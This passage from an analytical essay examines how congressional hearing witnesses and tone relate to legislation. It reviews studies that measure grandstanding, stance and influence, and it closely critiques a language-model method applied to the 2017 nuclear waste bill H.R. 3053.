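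But the July bills were about saving animals, so wildlife groups were natural supporters, and no large industry stood to lose much. One of the four groups in July, Safari Club International, represents hunters. The chair, Doc Hastings, had also proposed the drilling plan discussed at the September hearing, so a hearing on a drilling bill would have been a fairer comparison.

The extra environmental group therefore also fits Ban and colleagues' explanation that a committee with a bill invites the groups that care about it to show that the bill has support. Researchers can't tell from attendance records whether a committee invited a group for its knowledge or its endorsement. They would have to read the testimony and check whether the committee used any of it.

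### The choice of witnesses and the choice of words

Testimony can lean to one side because the chair invited more witnesses from that side or because the witnesses chose to stress one side of the story. Lee and Osgood (2019) found both at hearings on US trade agreements. Testimony leaned toward the benefits of trade, and chairs who favored trade tilted it further through the witnesses they chose.

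An invented example shows how the two causes can be pulled apart. Suppose that exporters spend 80 percent of their testimony on the benefits of trade and unions spend 20 percent. A neutral chair invites equal numbers of each, so benefits take up 50 percent of the testimony. A chair who favors trade invites seven exporters for every three unions. If everyone talks as before, the share rises to

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

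The extra 12 points come from the chair's choice of witnesses. If the exporters also become more enthusiastic and spend 90 percent of their time on benefits, the share rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. These last 7 points come from what the witnesses chose to say.

Even this split is uncertain. The exporters may sound more enthusiastic because the chair picked the most enthusiastic ones, in which case the chair's choice also accounts for some of the 7 points. Comparing the same people's testimony before different chairs would help, but few witnesses testify often enough. Witnesses may also adjust what they say to please whoever invited them.

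### Why the witness list can mislead

The majority chooses witnesses partly according to what it wants, and this can create a selection effect. Suppose chairs who want light rules hold 100 hearings and chairs who want strict rules hold another 100. The light-rule chairs get a weak law after 10 of their hearings and never get a strong one. Strict bills are harder to pass, so the strict chairs get a strong law after only 5 of theirs and never get a weak one. The witnesses do not affect these outcomes. But light-rule chairs hold 80 hearings with mostly industry witnesses and 20 with mostly critics, and strict chairs do the reverse.

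| Witnesses | Hearings | No law | Weak law | Strong law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly industry | 100 | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| Mostly critics | 100 | 94 | 2 | 4 |

When the hearings are sorted by what the chair wanted, the witnesses have no effect on the strength of the laws. Without that sorting, this table appears to show that industry witnesses produce weak laws and critics produce strong ones.

A chair's wishes are hard to observe, and party is a poor substitute because party control changes the mix of witnesses so little. A better measure would be the chair's record on the subject before the hearing, such as sponsored bills, votes and public statements. A researcher could also compare hearings before and after a change of chair within the same party.

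Another approach is to look for an event that changed witness lists for reasons unrelated to any particular bill. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment is close to this, since it reduced the number of researchers testifying before two committees. If those committees' bills then became weaker or failed more often than other committees' bills, the missing researchers might be one reason. But the closure also ended the office's own reports, and it came with a new majority that wanted different laws, so it would be hard to attribute the difference to the witness lists alone.

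### Connecting witnesses to laws

None of these studies tracks what happened to the bills. Ban and colleagues explain who gets invited and how much analysis witnesses offer, Dye explains the share of academics, and Ganz and Soule count the organizations that testify. *Who Testifies in Congress?* (Ban, Park and You, 2024) describes a database that lists the bill numbers discussed at each hearing, which researchers could use to trace the bills' outcomes.

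A researcher could match those bill numbers, along with the Congress and chamber, to the official records of committee votes, floor votes and signatures. The Congress is needed because bill numbers restart with each new one. The records would show which bills became law and how far the others got. The progress of failed bills matters because Congress enacts so few bills that even a large set of hearings might yield only a handful of laws on any one industry.

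Measuring the strength of a bill would take more work, because someone has to read the text and score it. Scoring only the final law would miss earlier changes, such as the drop in the first section's invented chatbot bill from 11 points as introduced to 4 after markup. A researcher who scored every bill at both stages could see whether bills lose more points after hearings dominated by industry than after others. The score as introduced would also give some idea of what the sponsors wanted before anyone testified.

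Researchers would also have to find each witness's position in the written statements, by hand or with software. When a panel covers several bills, like the three conservation bills of July 2011, they would have to do this separately for each bill, because a witness may view them differently. Bills that Congress folds into larger ones are even harder to track, because the number on the hearing record may belong to a bill that officially failed although most of its text became law.

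Nonlegislative hearings have no bill number to link them to legislation. A researcher could look for bills on the same subject that committee members introduced in the following two years, but some of those bills would be unrelated to the hearing. Comparing legislative text with hearing transcripts is slower but more reliable. At a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Blumenthal said that the subcommittee's legislative framework owed a good deal to its witnesses, and that it was possible to "tie the proposals to specific comments" by Altman and others. Checking this would require comparing the framework line by line with the transcripts and finding out which proposals Blumenthal had supported before Altman testified.

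## How the tone of a hearing is measured

To measure the tone of a hearing, researchers have to interpret what people said. Political scientists first did this by hand and have more recently trained software on transcripts. Most of their measures capture related qualities, such as one-sidedness or partisanship, rather than friendliness itself, so any claim that friendly hearings lead to weak laws depends on the choice of measure.

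### Rival committees

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones began by using congressional hearings and an index of magazine articles to trace attention over decades to nine individual issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, *Studying Policy Dynamics*). That work grew into the Policy Agendas Project, whose database of hearings many later researchers have used.

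Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed a series of issues through hearings and found that particular committees had a significant bias on an issue. An agriculture committee, for instance, is likely to treat pesticides as a way to protect crops, while a health committee is likely to treat them as a poison in food. The researchers also found that new committees often claimed an issue once people had redefined it. The tone of hearings on an industry can therefore turn hostile without any member changing their mind, because a different committee now holds them.

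*Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) examines how committees use hearings to compete for control of issues. Strict rules determine which committee considers a bill, but committees have more freedom to hold hearings without one. Talbert and colleagues expected ambitious chairs to use these nonlegislative hearings to claim new issues and force reluctant rival committees to act. They analyzed every committee hearing from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and interviewed committee staff. They found that nonlegislative hearings were particularly important for redefining issues and moving into other committees' territory.

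Suppose the agriculture committee controls pesticide law and sees no need to change it. The chair of a health subcommittee can't send a pesticide bill to the floor, but can invite sick farmworkers to testify. If newspapers cover the testimony, the agriculture committee might hold a friendly hearing with the manufacturers and write a weak law to avoid losing control of the subject. A researcher who linked hearings only to bills from the same committee would record no law after the hostile hearing and a weak law after the friendly one, even though the hostile hearing prompted the law.

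All four subjects involve risks to health or safety, which gave rival committees an obvious way to redefine them. Critics of an industry with less visible harms may find it harder to redefine the issue.

### One-sided hearings

In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (2020), Lewallen, Theriault and Jones gave two codes to each of 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all committee hearings in that period. They worked mainly from short summaries in a commercial index.

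A hearing's purpose could be to examine a problem, the implementation of an existing policy, or a proposed solution such as a bill or regulation. Its stance could be positional, if the committee heard only one side, or exploratory, if it heard several sides or neutral analysis. Phrases in the summary such as "objections to" or "need for" indicated a positional hearing, while "analysis of" or "differing views on" indicated an exploratory one.

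Lewallen and colleagues classed 69 percent of hearings as exploratory rather than one-sided, with shares ranging from 81 percent on defense to 55 percent on both education and banking and commerce. But a single witness who disagreed with the others was enough to make a hearing exploratory. The average hearing had eleven witnesses. A hearing with ten oil executives and one environmentalist would therefore count as exploratory, although most people would call it friendly to oil companies.

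The stance code also doesn't record whether witnesses favor or oppose an industry. Hearings where every witness praises the industry and hearings where every witness condemns it are both coded as positional, so the remaining 31 percent could be mostly friendly, mostly hostile or an even mix.

Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2016) concluded in *Congressional dysfunction* that members of Congress were receiving one-sided information. The later breakdown by issue gives a more mixed picture. Between 1971 and 2010, hearings became more one-sided on five of nineteen issues: social welfare, trade, housing, health, and public lands and water. They became less one-sided on defense and on science and technology, and showed no clear trend on the other twelve.

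Of the trends by issue, the one for science and technology is the most relevant to hearings about new industries. The share of these hearings that were exploratory rose by about 2 percentage points with each two-year Congress, while the share that discussed a proposed solution fell by about 4 points, the steepest drop on any issue. Committees were hearing a wider range of views on technology but spending less of their time on proposed solutions.

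A one-sided hearing can also cause trouble for a popular bill. Lewallen and colleagues describe a Senate bill against human trafficking. Its committee hearing featured four senators and four advocates, and the advocates all supported the bill, but none discussed its text in much detail. In March 2015, just before the bill was due to reach the floor, Democrats noticed a limit on abortion spending that had been in it for two months. After a heated fight, the Senate passed the bill 99–0. One dissenting witness might have revealed the problem while the committee could still change the text quietly.

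### Scoring grandstanding

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park scored about a million statements that members made at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. The link Park found between grandstanding and votes is based on these scores.

Park paid online workers to compare 3,000 paragraphs of 50 to 120 words in pairs. In each pair, the workers chose the paragraph that was more opinionated or grandstanding and less factual or information-seeking. To qualify, they had to answer at least five of six test questions correctly, and 169 of 387 volunteers did. Each paragraph went through 20 comparisons, which gave it a place on a continuous scale. Park then trained software on 2,700 of the paragraphs and tested it on the other 300, where its scores correlated at 0.70 with the workers' scores. Park used the software to score every statement from 0 to 100.

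Members grandstanded more when they had less power to legislate. The same member scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority under divided government, and 1.3 points higher when the other party also held the White House. These shifts are modest, since a member's score typically varies by 4.3 points over time. The House minority party grandstanded more than the majority in all ten Congresses, eight with Democrats in the minority and two with Republicans.

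Chairs' statements scored about 4.4 points lower than those of ordinary members, who have less influence over the bill but mostly determine a hearing's average score. Researchers trying to predict what a committee will do should probably score the chair separately.

Park's grandstanding score counts praise for a person or institution, along with denunciation, taking a position on a policy, and questions meant to embarrass a witness, so it does not measure hostility. A senator who praises an executive could score about the same as one who denounces the same executive. The workers also judged each paragraph without its context, so they could miss an attack that began in the previous one. Their instructions, which *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reproduces, warn that a paragraph may come from a longer speech.

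*Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) combined these scores with the codes for a hearing's purpose. On average, hearings about a problem scored about 0.65 points higher than hearings about a proposed solution and 1.4 points higher than hearings about implementation. Members therefore grandstand a little more at hearings with no bill to pass, which is another reason to compare legislative and nonlegislative hearings separately. Science and technology hearings had the lowest average scores of any issue, although Lewallen and colleagues think this may be changing as technology becomes more politically divisive.

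### Software trained on transcripts

Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, studied the questions members ask. They used software to split transcripts of 16,130 House and Senate hearings from 2003 to 2022 into 3.3 million remarks, and in a manual check, about 94 percent of the splits were correct. They trained a language model to tell questions from answers, using question sessions on Reddit and written questions from the UK Parliament. The model was about 87 percent accurate on congressional remarks they had labeled by hand, and most of its mistakes involved questions.

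Rudra and colleagues next tested whether software could predict a member's party from a question alone. It was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the party that asked more questions. Accuracy rose to 92 percent when the speakers' names were left in the text, but only because the software had learned which names belonged to which party. It could not tell majority members from minority members.

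Accuracy varied by committee. The software reached 72 percent on the House Oversight Committee, but Republicans had asked 70 percent of the questions in that test, so the gain over guessing was only about 2 points. On the two chambers' Veterans' Affairs committees, it reached 61 percent where guessing would have reached 50, a gain of 11 points. Rudra and colleagues describe partisan language as easier to detect at Oversight than at Veterans' Affairs, but the gain over guessing suggests the opposite. The gain was 9 to 10 points at the House Energy and Commerce and Financial Services committees, which often question companies.

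A difference between the parties still doesn't measure tone, because one party may ask a drug company about prices and the other about research without either being hostile. Rudra and colleagues also found that Democrats used more positive language, while Republicans used more assertive and hedging words. A tone score based on positive words could therefore overstate how friendly Democrats were to witnesses they were pressing hard.

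Other researchers have measured support for an industry more directly. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, collected records of 32,697 hearings from 1997 to January 2024, nearly all with transcripts. As a demonstration, they measured support for fossil fuels at House Energy and Commerce hearings. Of 1,000 sentences they labeled by hand, 133 favored more fossil fuel use, 183 favored less, 393 were neutral and 291 were irrelevant. They then trained software on these labels and applied it to about 160,000 sentences containing energy-related words.

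Each hearing's score is the number of sentences in favor minus the number against, divided by the number of relevant sentences. If a hearing has 200 relevant sentences, with 50 in favor and 30 against, the score is

(50 − 30) / 200 = 10 percent.

A hearing with 80 sentences on each side scores zero, and so does one where nobody expressed a view. The formula also combines members' and witnesses' sentences, so a high score could mean that members were friendly to oil companies or that most of the witnesses worked for them.

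The software was much better at finding relevant sentences than at judging which side they took. Hiray and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.89 for relevance but only 0.62 for direction. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when software misses cases or flags the wrong ones. The labelers disagreed most often about direction, so part of the difficulty is that many sentences are ambiguous.

In *WIBACong*, Irani, Park and colleagues (2024) looked for arguments, which they define as claims with at least one supporting reason. Their software processes each speech three sentences at a time, flags the arguments, identifies their topics and labels each argument for or against its topic. It found 472 arguments for and 206 against in 14 hearings on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and 1,010 for and 1,012 against in 26 hearings on abortion. The GMO counts don't show that the hearings favored the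 biotechnology industry, because an argument counted as "for" might support organic farming.

Irani and colleagues also compared witnesses' arguments with members' arguments. They found only one statistically significant difference: the arguments were more similar when Republicans held the majority than when they were in the minority. They interpret this as a sign that Republican majorities invite more biased witnesses. The evidence for that is limited, because the study covered only 40 hearings on two topics and the software that matched similar arguments had an F1 score of only 0.60 on a standard test. Members might also have picked up arguments from the witnesses.

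### One question, several codes

Park trained the online workers with a question from a member to a witness who had proposed a budget cut. The member called the program "extraordinarily important", claimed to be "very passionate about it", and asked why the witness wanted to cut it by nearly 40 percent. In Park's answer key, this question ranked higher for grandstanding than a plain question about staffing in the military health system. The other codes in the table are what each method's rules would probably produce.

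| Measure | Likely code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Park's grandstanding score | Grandstanding | The member takes a position and challenges the witness |
| Rudra and colleagues' labels | A question | The label doesn't record whether a question is friendly |
| Lewallen and colleagues' stance code | Exploratory, if the summary mentions an "explanation of" the cut | The coders used summaries of the hearing, not members' exact words |
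| Hiray and colleagues' labels, adapted to this program | Support for the program, with the question itself left out | Their rules treat questions as irrelevant unless they are rhetorical |
| A count of positive words | Friendly | "Important" and "passionate" are positive words |

The member is friendly to the program but unfriendly to the witness's proposal, so these codes can all be reasonable. The same problem arises when a senator praises a technology and attacks the company that sells it. To tell whether a hearing was friendly to an industry, researchers need to record whom or what each remark supports. The staff ratings that Eldes and colleagues collected came closer to doing this, though only for government witnesses.

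### Why investors might welcome a hostile hearing

Investors have a financial reason to judge correctly what a hearing means for a company. Jason Ridge and three other management researchers examined 622 appearances before Congress by representatives of Fortune 500 companies from 2004 to 2014. They used an event study, which compares how a company's share price moved around a particular date with how it would normally have moved. According to the University of Arkansas' *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019), investors responded favorably to testimony on average. The gains were larger for chief executives and other senior witnesses, for longer testimony, and before committees with direct authority over the company's industry. They were also larger when members' tone was negative.

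Ridge and colleagues partly attribute the effect of negative tone to attention. They suggest that investors look into a contentious hearing and are reassured that the company can cope. But media coverage had no significant effect on the share price, which weakens this explanation unless investors follow hearings without relying on the press.

Investors may also have expected a worse hearing. Share prices already reflect expectations, so a harsh hearing can raise them if it reveals no new scandal or serious bill. The shares may have fallen when the committee announced the hearing, in which case the later gain would be only a partial recovery.

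The result also fits the idea that hostile hearings substitute for legislation, but share prices alone can't show whether investors expect no law or a weak one. Suppose a strong law would reduce a company's value by 4 percent and investors give it a 50 percent chance, so the expected loss is 2 percent. If the hearing convinces them that the chance is only 25 percent, the expected loss falls to 1 percent and the shares rise by about 1 percent. The shares would rise by the same amount if investors still saw a 50 percent chance of a law but expected it to reduce the company's value by only 2 percent.

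If investors were mainly revising their expectations about legislation, rival companies' shares should rise too, because a new law would usually cover the whole industry. Ridge and colleagues tested for this, but the results were inconclusive. The gains may therefore reflect investors' opinion of the company more than their expectations about the law. Investors may see an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence, and a chief executive's calm under attack as a sign of good management.

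### The missing test against laws

None of these studies tests a hearing's tone against the laws that followed. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) tested grandstanding scores against election results. Hiray and colleagues tested their fossil fuel scores against an energy share fund and found that a more favorable hearing tended to precede higher returns over the next five or six days. They found this in a subset of hearings selected using three filters, two based on recent market movements, so it may not apply to hearings in general. Rudra and colleagues leave links to policy change for future work.

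Lewallen and colleagues come closest to linking hearings to legislative outcomes, but they study only broad issues and use only the purpose code. They report that voting in Congress became more prone to party polarization on six issues, including health and science and technology, and that the share of hearings about proposed solutions fell on all six. This fits the idea that members who learn less about proposals in committee rely more on party leaders. But the same pattern would appear if party leaders had taken over lawmaking first, leaving committees with fewer proposals to discuss.

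Hiray and colleagues' records include the bill numbers that each hearing mentioned, so the test proposed earlier for witness lists would also work for tone. Errors in the tone score would make any real effect harder to see, though. If the true correlation between tone and the strength of bills were 0.3, and the software's scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the true tone, the researcher would observe a correlation of only about

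0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21,

and would need roughly twice as many hearings to detect it. Averaging many remarks from the same hearing would reduce random errors. It would not help if the software consistently misjudged one party's way of speaking, and the differences that Rudra and colleagues found between Democrats and Republicans make that a real possibility.

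## Whether testimony changes bills and their chances

Testimony could change a bill's chances of becoming law or what the bill says. The evidence on chances is mostly about advocacy in general. To study changes to the text, researchers have built software that compares testimony with successive versions of a bill, but they tested it on a hearing held three months after the committee had rewritten the bill.

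### A bill's chances

The sociologist Paul Burstein followed a sample of policy proposals and looked for a link between advocacy and policy change. According to his *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), advocacy reported in newspapers and other printed sources had "virtually no impact". This fits the earlier finding, from 98 policy issues, that most lobbying campaigns fail to change policy.

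Burstein suggests that hearings could be an exception, because members of Congress ask for this advocacy. Witnesses are often experts, can support their claims with written reports, and have to answer questions. Many theorists expect advocates to gain influence by providing information that helps members do their jobs better or get reelected. These two kinds of information could have opposite effects on a bill. An engineer's evidence that a safety test works could help a strict bill pass, while a warning that the same bill would close a factory in a member's district could help defeat it. Counting only the witnesses for and against the bill would not show this difference.

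Groups that testify may have other advantages. *Impact of Interest Group Testimony on Lawmaking in Congress* (2009), a doctoral dissertation, predicts that well-funded groups with a reputation for expertise will get more access to hearings and more influence in them. They can also afford lobbyists, so the bills they support might do better even if their testimony had no effect.

Comparing bills that had hearings with bills that did not is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose members introduce 1,000 bills, and 100 of them have sponsors who belong to the majority party and sit on the committee. Ten percent of those 100 become law, with or without a hearing, compared with 1 percent of the other 900. The committee holds hearings on 60 bills from the favored group and 40 from the rest. The expected number of laws among the 100 bills with hearings is

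60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.01 = 6.4,

or 6.4 percent. Among the 900 bills without hearings it is

40 × 0.10 + 860 × 0.01 = 12.6,

or 1.4 percent. Bills with hearings become law more than four times as often, although the hearings had no effect.

One remedy is to first estimate each bill's chances at introduction. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) describes a model that predicts enactment from a bill's earliest text and from facts such as the chamber, the month, and whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party and sits on the committee. Researchers could add the hearing's witness mix and tone to such a model. If friendly hearings still predicted enactment, the sponsor's position could not explain the link, but the chair's private intentions might. The model would not distinguish weak laws from strong ones, because it predicts only enactment.

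### Tracing testimony into the text

Most bills never change after a member introduces them. In the test data for that prediction model, 87 percent of bills still had only their original version. Testimony cannot have altered the text of those bills, though it may have helped to stop some of them. Studies of edits therefore miss one way a friendly hearing could help an industry, by persuading members that they don't need a law.

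Other bills change completely. H.R. 3590 began in 2009 as a short bill on housing taxes for service members, and the Senate turned it into the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Matching hearings to laws by bill number alone could therefore lead a researcher to credit testimony about military housing with influencing a health insurance law.

Bosley and colleagues try to avoid such mistakes by comparing a bill's text before and after a hearing. They tested the method on H.R. 3053, a 2017 bill on nuclear waste. The federal government had promised to start collecting used fuel from power plants by 1998, but its planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had stalled. The bill aimed to restart work on the repository and let the Energy Department store waste elsewhere in the meantime.

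The method has four steps:

1. An ordinary computer program compares the bill as introduced with the bill as the committee reported it to the House. It found 11 differences.
2. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, groups the differences into changes of policy and sorts them by type. It found nine changes, of which six were technical, two only reorganized the text and one was symbolic. None was political, meaning a decision about who gets money or authority.
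3. The model reads each speech at the hearing and decides which changes it is relevant to. With 112 speeches and nine changes there were 1,008 possible pairs, and the model judged 96 of them relevant.
4. For each change, the model reads all the relevant speeches together and gives each one three scores from 0 to 3. They cover how early the speaker raised the point, how much the speech added, and how closely it matches the new text.

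Multiplying the three scores gives the speech's weight. A speech that is first to raise an idea, supplies critical information and matches the bill directly gets 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, while one that matches the bill just as closely but repeats an old point and adds little gets 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. A zero on any scale makes the weight zero. Multiplying also makes a score of 2 count exactly twice as much as a score of 1, which is hard to justify if 1 stands for a "minor elaboration" and 2 for "significant evidence".

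Of the 96 relevant pairs, 82 showed some match with the text. In 45 of those, or 55 percent, the model classified the speech as having framed the problem in a way that shaped the provision. It attributed 15 matches to a proposed solution, 15 to technical details and six to a broader conceptual framework. Only one was a near-verbatim adoption of a witness's words. The model rated 48 of the 82 matches as only tangential.

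Bosley and colleagues count 14 pairs as high-impact, but they define that in two conflicting ways. One definition requires a score of at least 2 on all three scales, which means a weight of at least 8, and the other requires a weight of at least 6. Only the ten pairs that reached 8 meet the stricter definition.

If these results were sound, they would support the framing route. Bosley and colleagues conclude that the committee was gathering information and deliberating, and they find no support for the theory that members use hearings to take positions. They also say the method needs systematic validation before anyone applies it widely, and the public record of this one bill is enough to show why.

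### The hearing came after the edits

Bosley and colleagues looked for a hearing between the dates of the two versions, but a committee can vote on a bill months before it files the text with the House. The dates below come from ProPublica's *H.R.3053*, a list of actions on the bill, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report, *Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017* (2017).

| Date | What happened |
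|---|---|
| April 26, 2017 | An Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the draft bill |
| June 15, 2017 | The subcommittee approved the draft without amendment |
| June 26, 2017 | Representative John Shimkus introduced the bill |
| June 28, 2017 | The full committee amended the bill and approved it, 49 to 4 |
| September 26, 2017 | The hearing that Bosley and colleagues analyzed took place |
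| October 19, 2017 | The committee reported the amended bill to the House |
| May 10, 2018 | The House passed the bill, 340 to 72 |
| May 14, 2018 | The Senate sent the bill to a committee, the last major action |

The committee amended the bill 90 days before the September hearing, so testimony there can't have caused the edits. Four of the main provisions that Bosley and colleagues trace to the testimony were already in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Amendment to H.R. 3053* (2017), a draft time-stamped 11:58 p.m. on June 27. They are a ban on moving government-owned waste to the first interim site before regulators rule on the repository, an exception if a ruling is "imminent", a duty to notify Congress, and a clause preserving federal responsibility for permanent disposal. The text the committee reported in October, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3053* (2017),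 uses the same wording.

The hearing also took place outside the three committees to which the House had referred the bill. The transcript is from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Examining America's Nuclear Waste Management and Storage* (2018). Bosley and colleagues name the correct subcommittee in their introduction but later place the hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The members who held this nonlegislative hearing could not amend the bill in committee.

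Some witnesses were discussing the amended text. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that the version already reported out was "a little improved" but in some respects worse than the draft, then described the new rules on interim storage and objected to them. Software that compares speeches with provisions will find a similarity when the speaker is describing the provision.

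David Victor, a professor who chaired a community panel at a closed nuclear plant in California, testified that communities near closed plants wanted their fuel moved first. The June amendment already required the Energy Department to give such plants priority at the first interim site, as far as existing contracts allowed. Because the amendment came before his testimony, the provision doesn't show that he persuaded the committee.

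The September testimony could still have influenced what the House did later, because members voted on a new substitute text in May 2018. Testing this would mean comparing the October version with the one the House passed, which Bosley and colleagues did not do.

Their trial accidentally provided a baseline, because the hearing it used can't have influenced the text. The software still rated the match between speech and text as clear or direct in 34 of the 96 relevant pairs, or 35 percent. A similar figure for a hearing held before a markup would therefore be no evidence of influence.

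### Who was at the hearing

Bosley and colleagues also give the number of witnesses as eight in one place and 14 in another, but the transcript shows that only five people testified. The 14 are probably those five plus the nine members of Congress who spoke. The method is supposed to measure the influence of outside witnesses, yet its high-impact speakers include Representatives Gary Palmer and Darrell Issa.

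| Speaker | Description in Bosley and colleagues | Description in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Katie Tubb | Heritage Foundation in one table, Southern Company, a utility, in another | Policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a think tank |
| Anthony O'Donnell | Nevada state official | Member of Maryland's Public Service Commission |
| Edwin Lyman | "Rep. Michigan" | Senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists |
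| Chuck Smith | "Rep. Nebraska" | County council member from South Carolina |

These mistakes affect the findings because one aim of the method is to compare types of witness. Bosley and colleagues report that federal agencies exerted their influence mainly through technical details, in 65 percent of instances, but no federal agency testified. They also treat Tubb's high scores as evidence of a utility's expertise, although Tubb worked for a think tank and argued that nuclear companies should take responsibility for their own waste.

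The most impressive matches also fail when checked against the bill. Tubb and O'Donnell each received the maximum weight of 27, Tubb for proposing the "imminent" exception with a ten-year limit and O'Donnell for language that preserved the government's duty to dispose of the waste. Bosley and colleagues quote a passage of the bill in support of each, but neither passage is in the reported text. Nobody proposes an "imminent" exception in the spoken part of the hearing, though the online transcript leaves out the witnesses' written statements. Palmer received a weight of 18 for the duty to notify Congress, but asked about legal settlements, budget rules and delays at Yucca Mountain.

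The evidence against position-taking has a similar problem. Bosley and colleagues say the committee deleted two "Sense of Congress" statements, which express an opinion and have no legal force, and that no testimony addressed them. The reported bill, however, contains two such statements. One asks the Energy Department to avoid Las Vegas when it moves waste, and the other opposes long-term storage near the Great Lakes. According to the committee's report, members added the Great Lakes statement at the June markup. A member from a Great Lakes state could have told voters about it the same day, so if anything it fits the position-taking theory, which Bosley and colleagues reject.

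Bosley and colleagues also say that the committee avoided political questions such as giving states a veto over waste sites. But the reported bill lets the Energy Department use a privately licensed interim site only if the governor, the local government and any affected tribe approve. It also sets annual payments to states that host waste. Their data included no political changes, so they could not test whether testimony affects technical provisions more than political ones.

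Even the reference list wrongly credits *Hearings on the Hill*, the 2024 book by Ban and colleagues, to Park alone and dates it 2022. Bosley and colleagues plan to compare the software's judgments with those of human coders. Reading one transcript and one bill would have caught most of these mistakes.

### What came before the markup

The right hearing to study is the one on April 26, when the responsible subcommittee heard ten witnesses on the draft. Five were members of Congress, four of them from Nevada. The others were O'Donnell and Lyman, along with a former head of the federal waste program, a representative of a nuclear industry council and the president of a labor union. The committee's report also lists nine hearings in the previous Congress that dealt with parts of the problem, with 37 witnesses in all.

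One request from the April hearing, to require Nevada's consent to the repository, clearly failed. According to the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects, a state body, the four Nevada members supported a separate bill with this requirement. The agency says that neither the subcommittee nor the full committee considered adding it to H.R. 3053, although the full committee did vote for a consent process elsewhere in the bill. Nevada is an interested party, but the reported text supports its complaint. That text lets governors refuse a private interim site, while Nevada gets payments and a clause saying that accepting them does not imply consent to the repository.

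Lyman also failed to get the change he wanted. He had criticized the draft in April and wanted a firm link between interim storage and a permanent repository, so that temporary sites would not become permanent. The committee then loosened the link. The draft would have made the Energy Department wait for a decision on the repository before signing any interim storage agreement. RadWaste Monitor's *House Panel Passes Bill to Jump-Start Nuclear Waste Storage* (2017) reported that the amended bill let the department sign a contract while it waited.

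Bargaining between the parties may explain the change better than testimony. *House Panel Advances Pro-Yucca Nuclear Waste Bill* (Schneidmiller, 2017) reported that Democrats offered three amendments at the subcommittee markup on June 15, then withdrew them to keep negotiating the wording. Thirteen days later the full committee approved the revised bill with only four votes against. Someone at the April hearing may have asked for early storage contracts, but to credit the testimony, a researcher would have to show that the negotiators got the idea there.

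Testimony is more likely to have influenced a less contentious provision. Kelly Horn, speaking for a group of Midwestern states, had testified that federal grants for transporting waste paid only for training, because the Energy Department read the law narrowly. The June amendment added money and other help for safety during the shipments themselves. The committee's report describes Horn's complaint and then explains that the bill clarifies what the grants can pay for. Horn was not among the April witnesses, so the testimony probably came from one of the earlier hearings, and a study of only the latest hearing would have missed it.

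The testimony identified a specific defect, and the new text later fixed it. The fix is also the kind of technical detail we would expect from the information route. This doesn't prove that the testimony caused the change, since state officials could have made the same request in private, and committees have good reason to write reports that make them look well informed.

None of these edits became law, because the bill stopped in the Senate after receiving 340 votes in the House. The April hearing wasn't friendly to industry by witness affiliation, since only one of the ten witnesses spoke for a nuclear industry group. Yet the bill contained much that nuclear companies could like. It would have suspended a fee that the government charges utilities, worth about $1.5 billion over ten years by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, and overridden state and local rules on hazardous waste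 bound for the repository. One bill can't show whether this is common, but it does show that a witness list can be a poor guide to a bill's contents.

### How to run a fairer test

A study of many bills would need the date of each markup and the date the committee reported the bill. It would compare the last text before the hearing with the text that came out of the markup. Hearings held after a markup could then serve as the placebo group. If the software found a clear match in 45 percent of relevant pairs at earlier hearings and 35 percent at later ones, only the 10-point difference could be evidence of influence. Some of that difference might arise because witnesses and members had read the same reports beforehand.

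The model's instructions matter too. Before the model scores any speech, Bosley and colleagues ask it, "What is the story of influence here?", which assumes that there was influence. A neutral prompt would ask whether the provision has an earlier source and give the model previous drafts and older bills to search. Human readers should check a sample without knowing which hearings came too late to affect the bill.

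Bosley and colleagues suggest a stronger comparison for future research, between House and Senate committees that consider identical bills at about the same time but hear different witnesses. If a safeguard that only the House witnesses requested then appeared only in the House bill, testimony would be a plausible cause. But the chairs might also want different laws and choose their witnesses accordingly. It would help to find witnesses who testified before one committee but missed the other's hearing for an unrelated reason, such as illness or a canceled flight.

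Bosley and colleagues put the software's cost at 5 to 10 cents for each hearing and bill, so a large study of 1,000 of them would cost $50 to $100, far less than paying people to check the results. Hiray and colleagues' transcripts could supply the hearings.

Such a study would also have to record whether each edit strengthened or weakened the bill. The weight measures only how much a speech might have mattered, so a company witness who gets a right to sue removed would receive the same weight as a parent who gets it restored. In the invented chatbot bill, the markup cut enforcement from 3 points to 1. If the clause that did this matched what a company had asked for, the researcher would record a two-point loss next to the speech's weight.

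## State smoking laws scored against their hearings

The studies of Congress described so far measure the hearing or the bill, but none compares a hearing's witnesses with a score for the law. Two studies of state legislatures make that comparison for workplace smoking laws. They are Apollonio, Lopipero and Bero (2007), *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions*, and Apollonio and Bero (2009), *Evidence and argument in policymaking*. Both cover Utah, South Dakota, Florida, Oregon, North Dakota and Louisiana.

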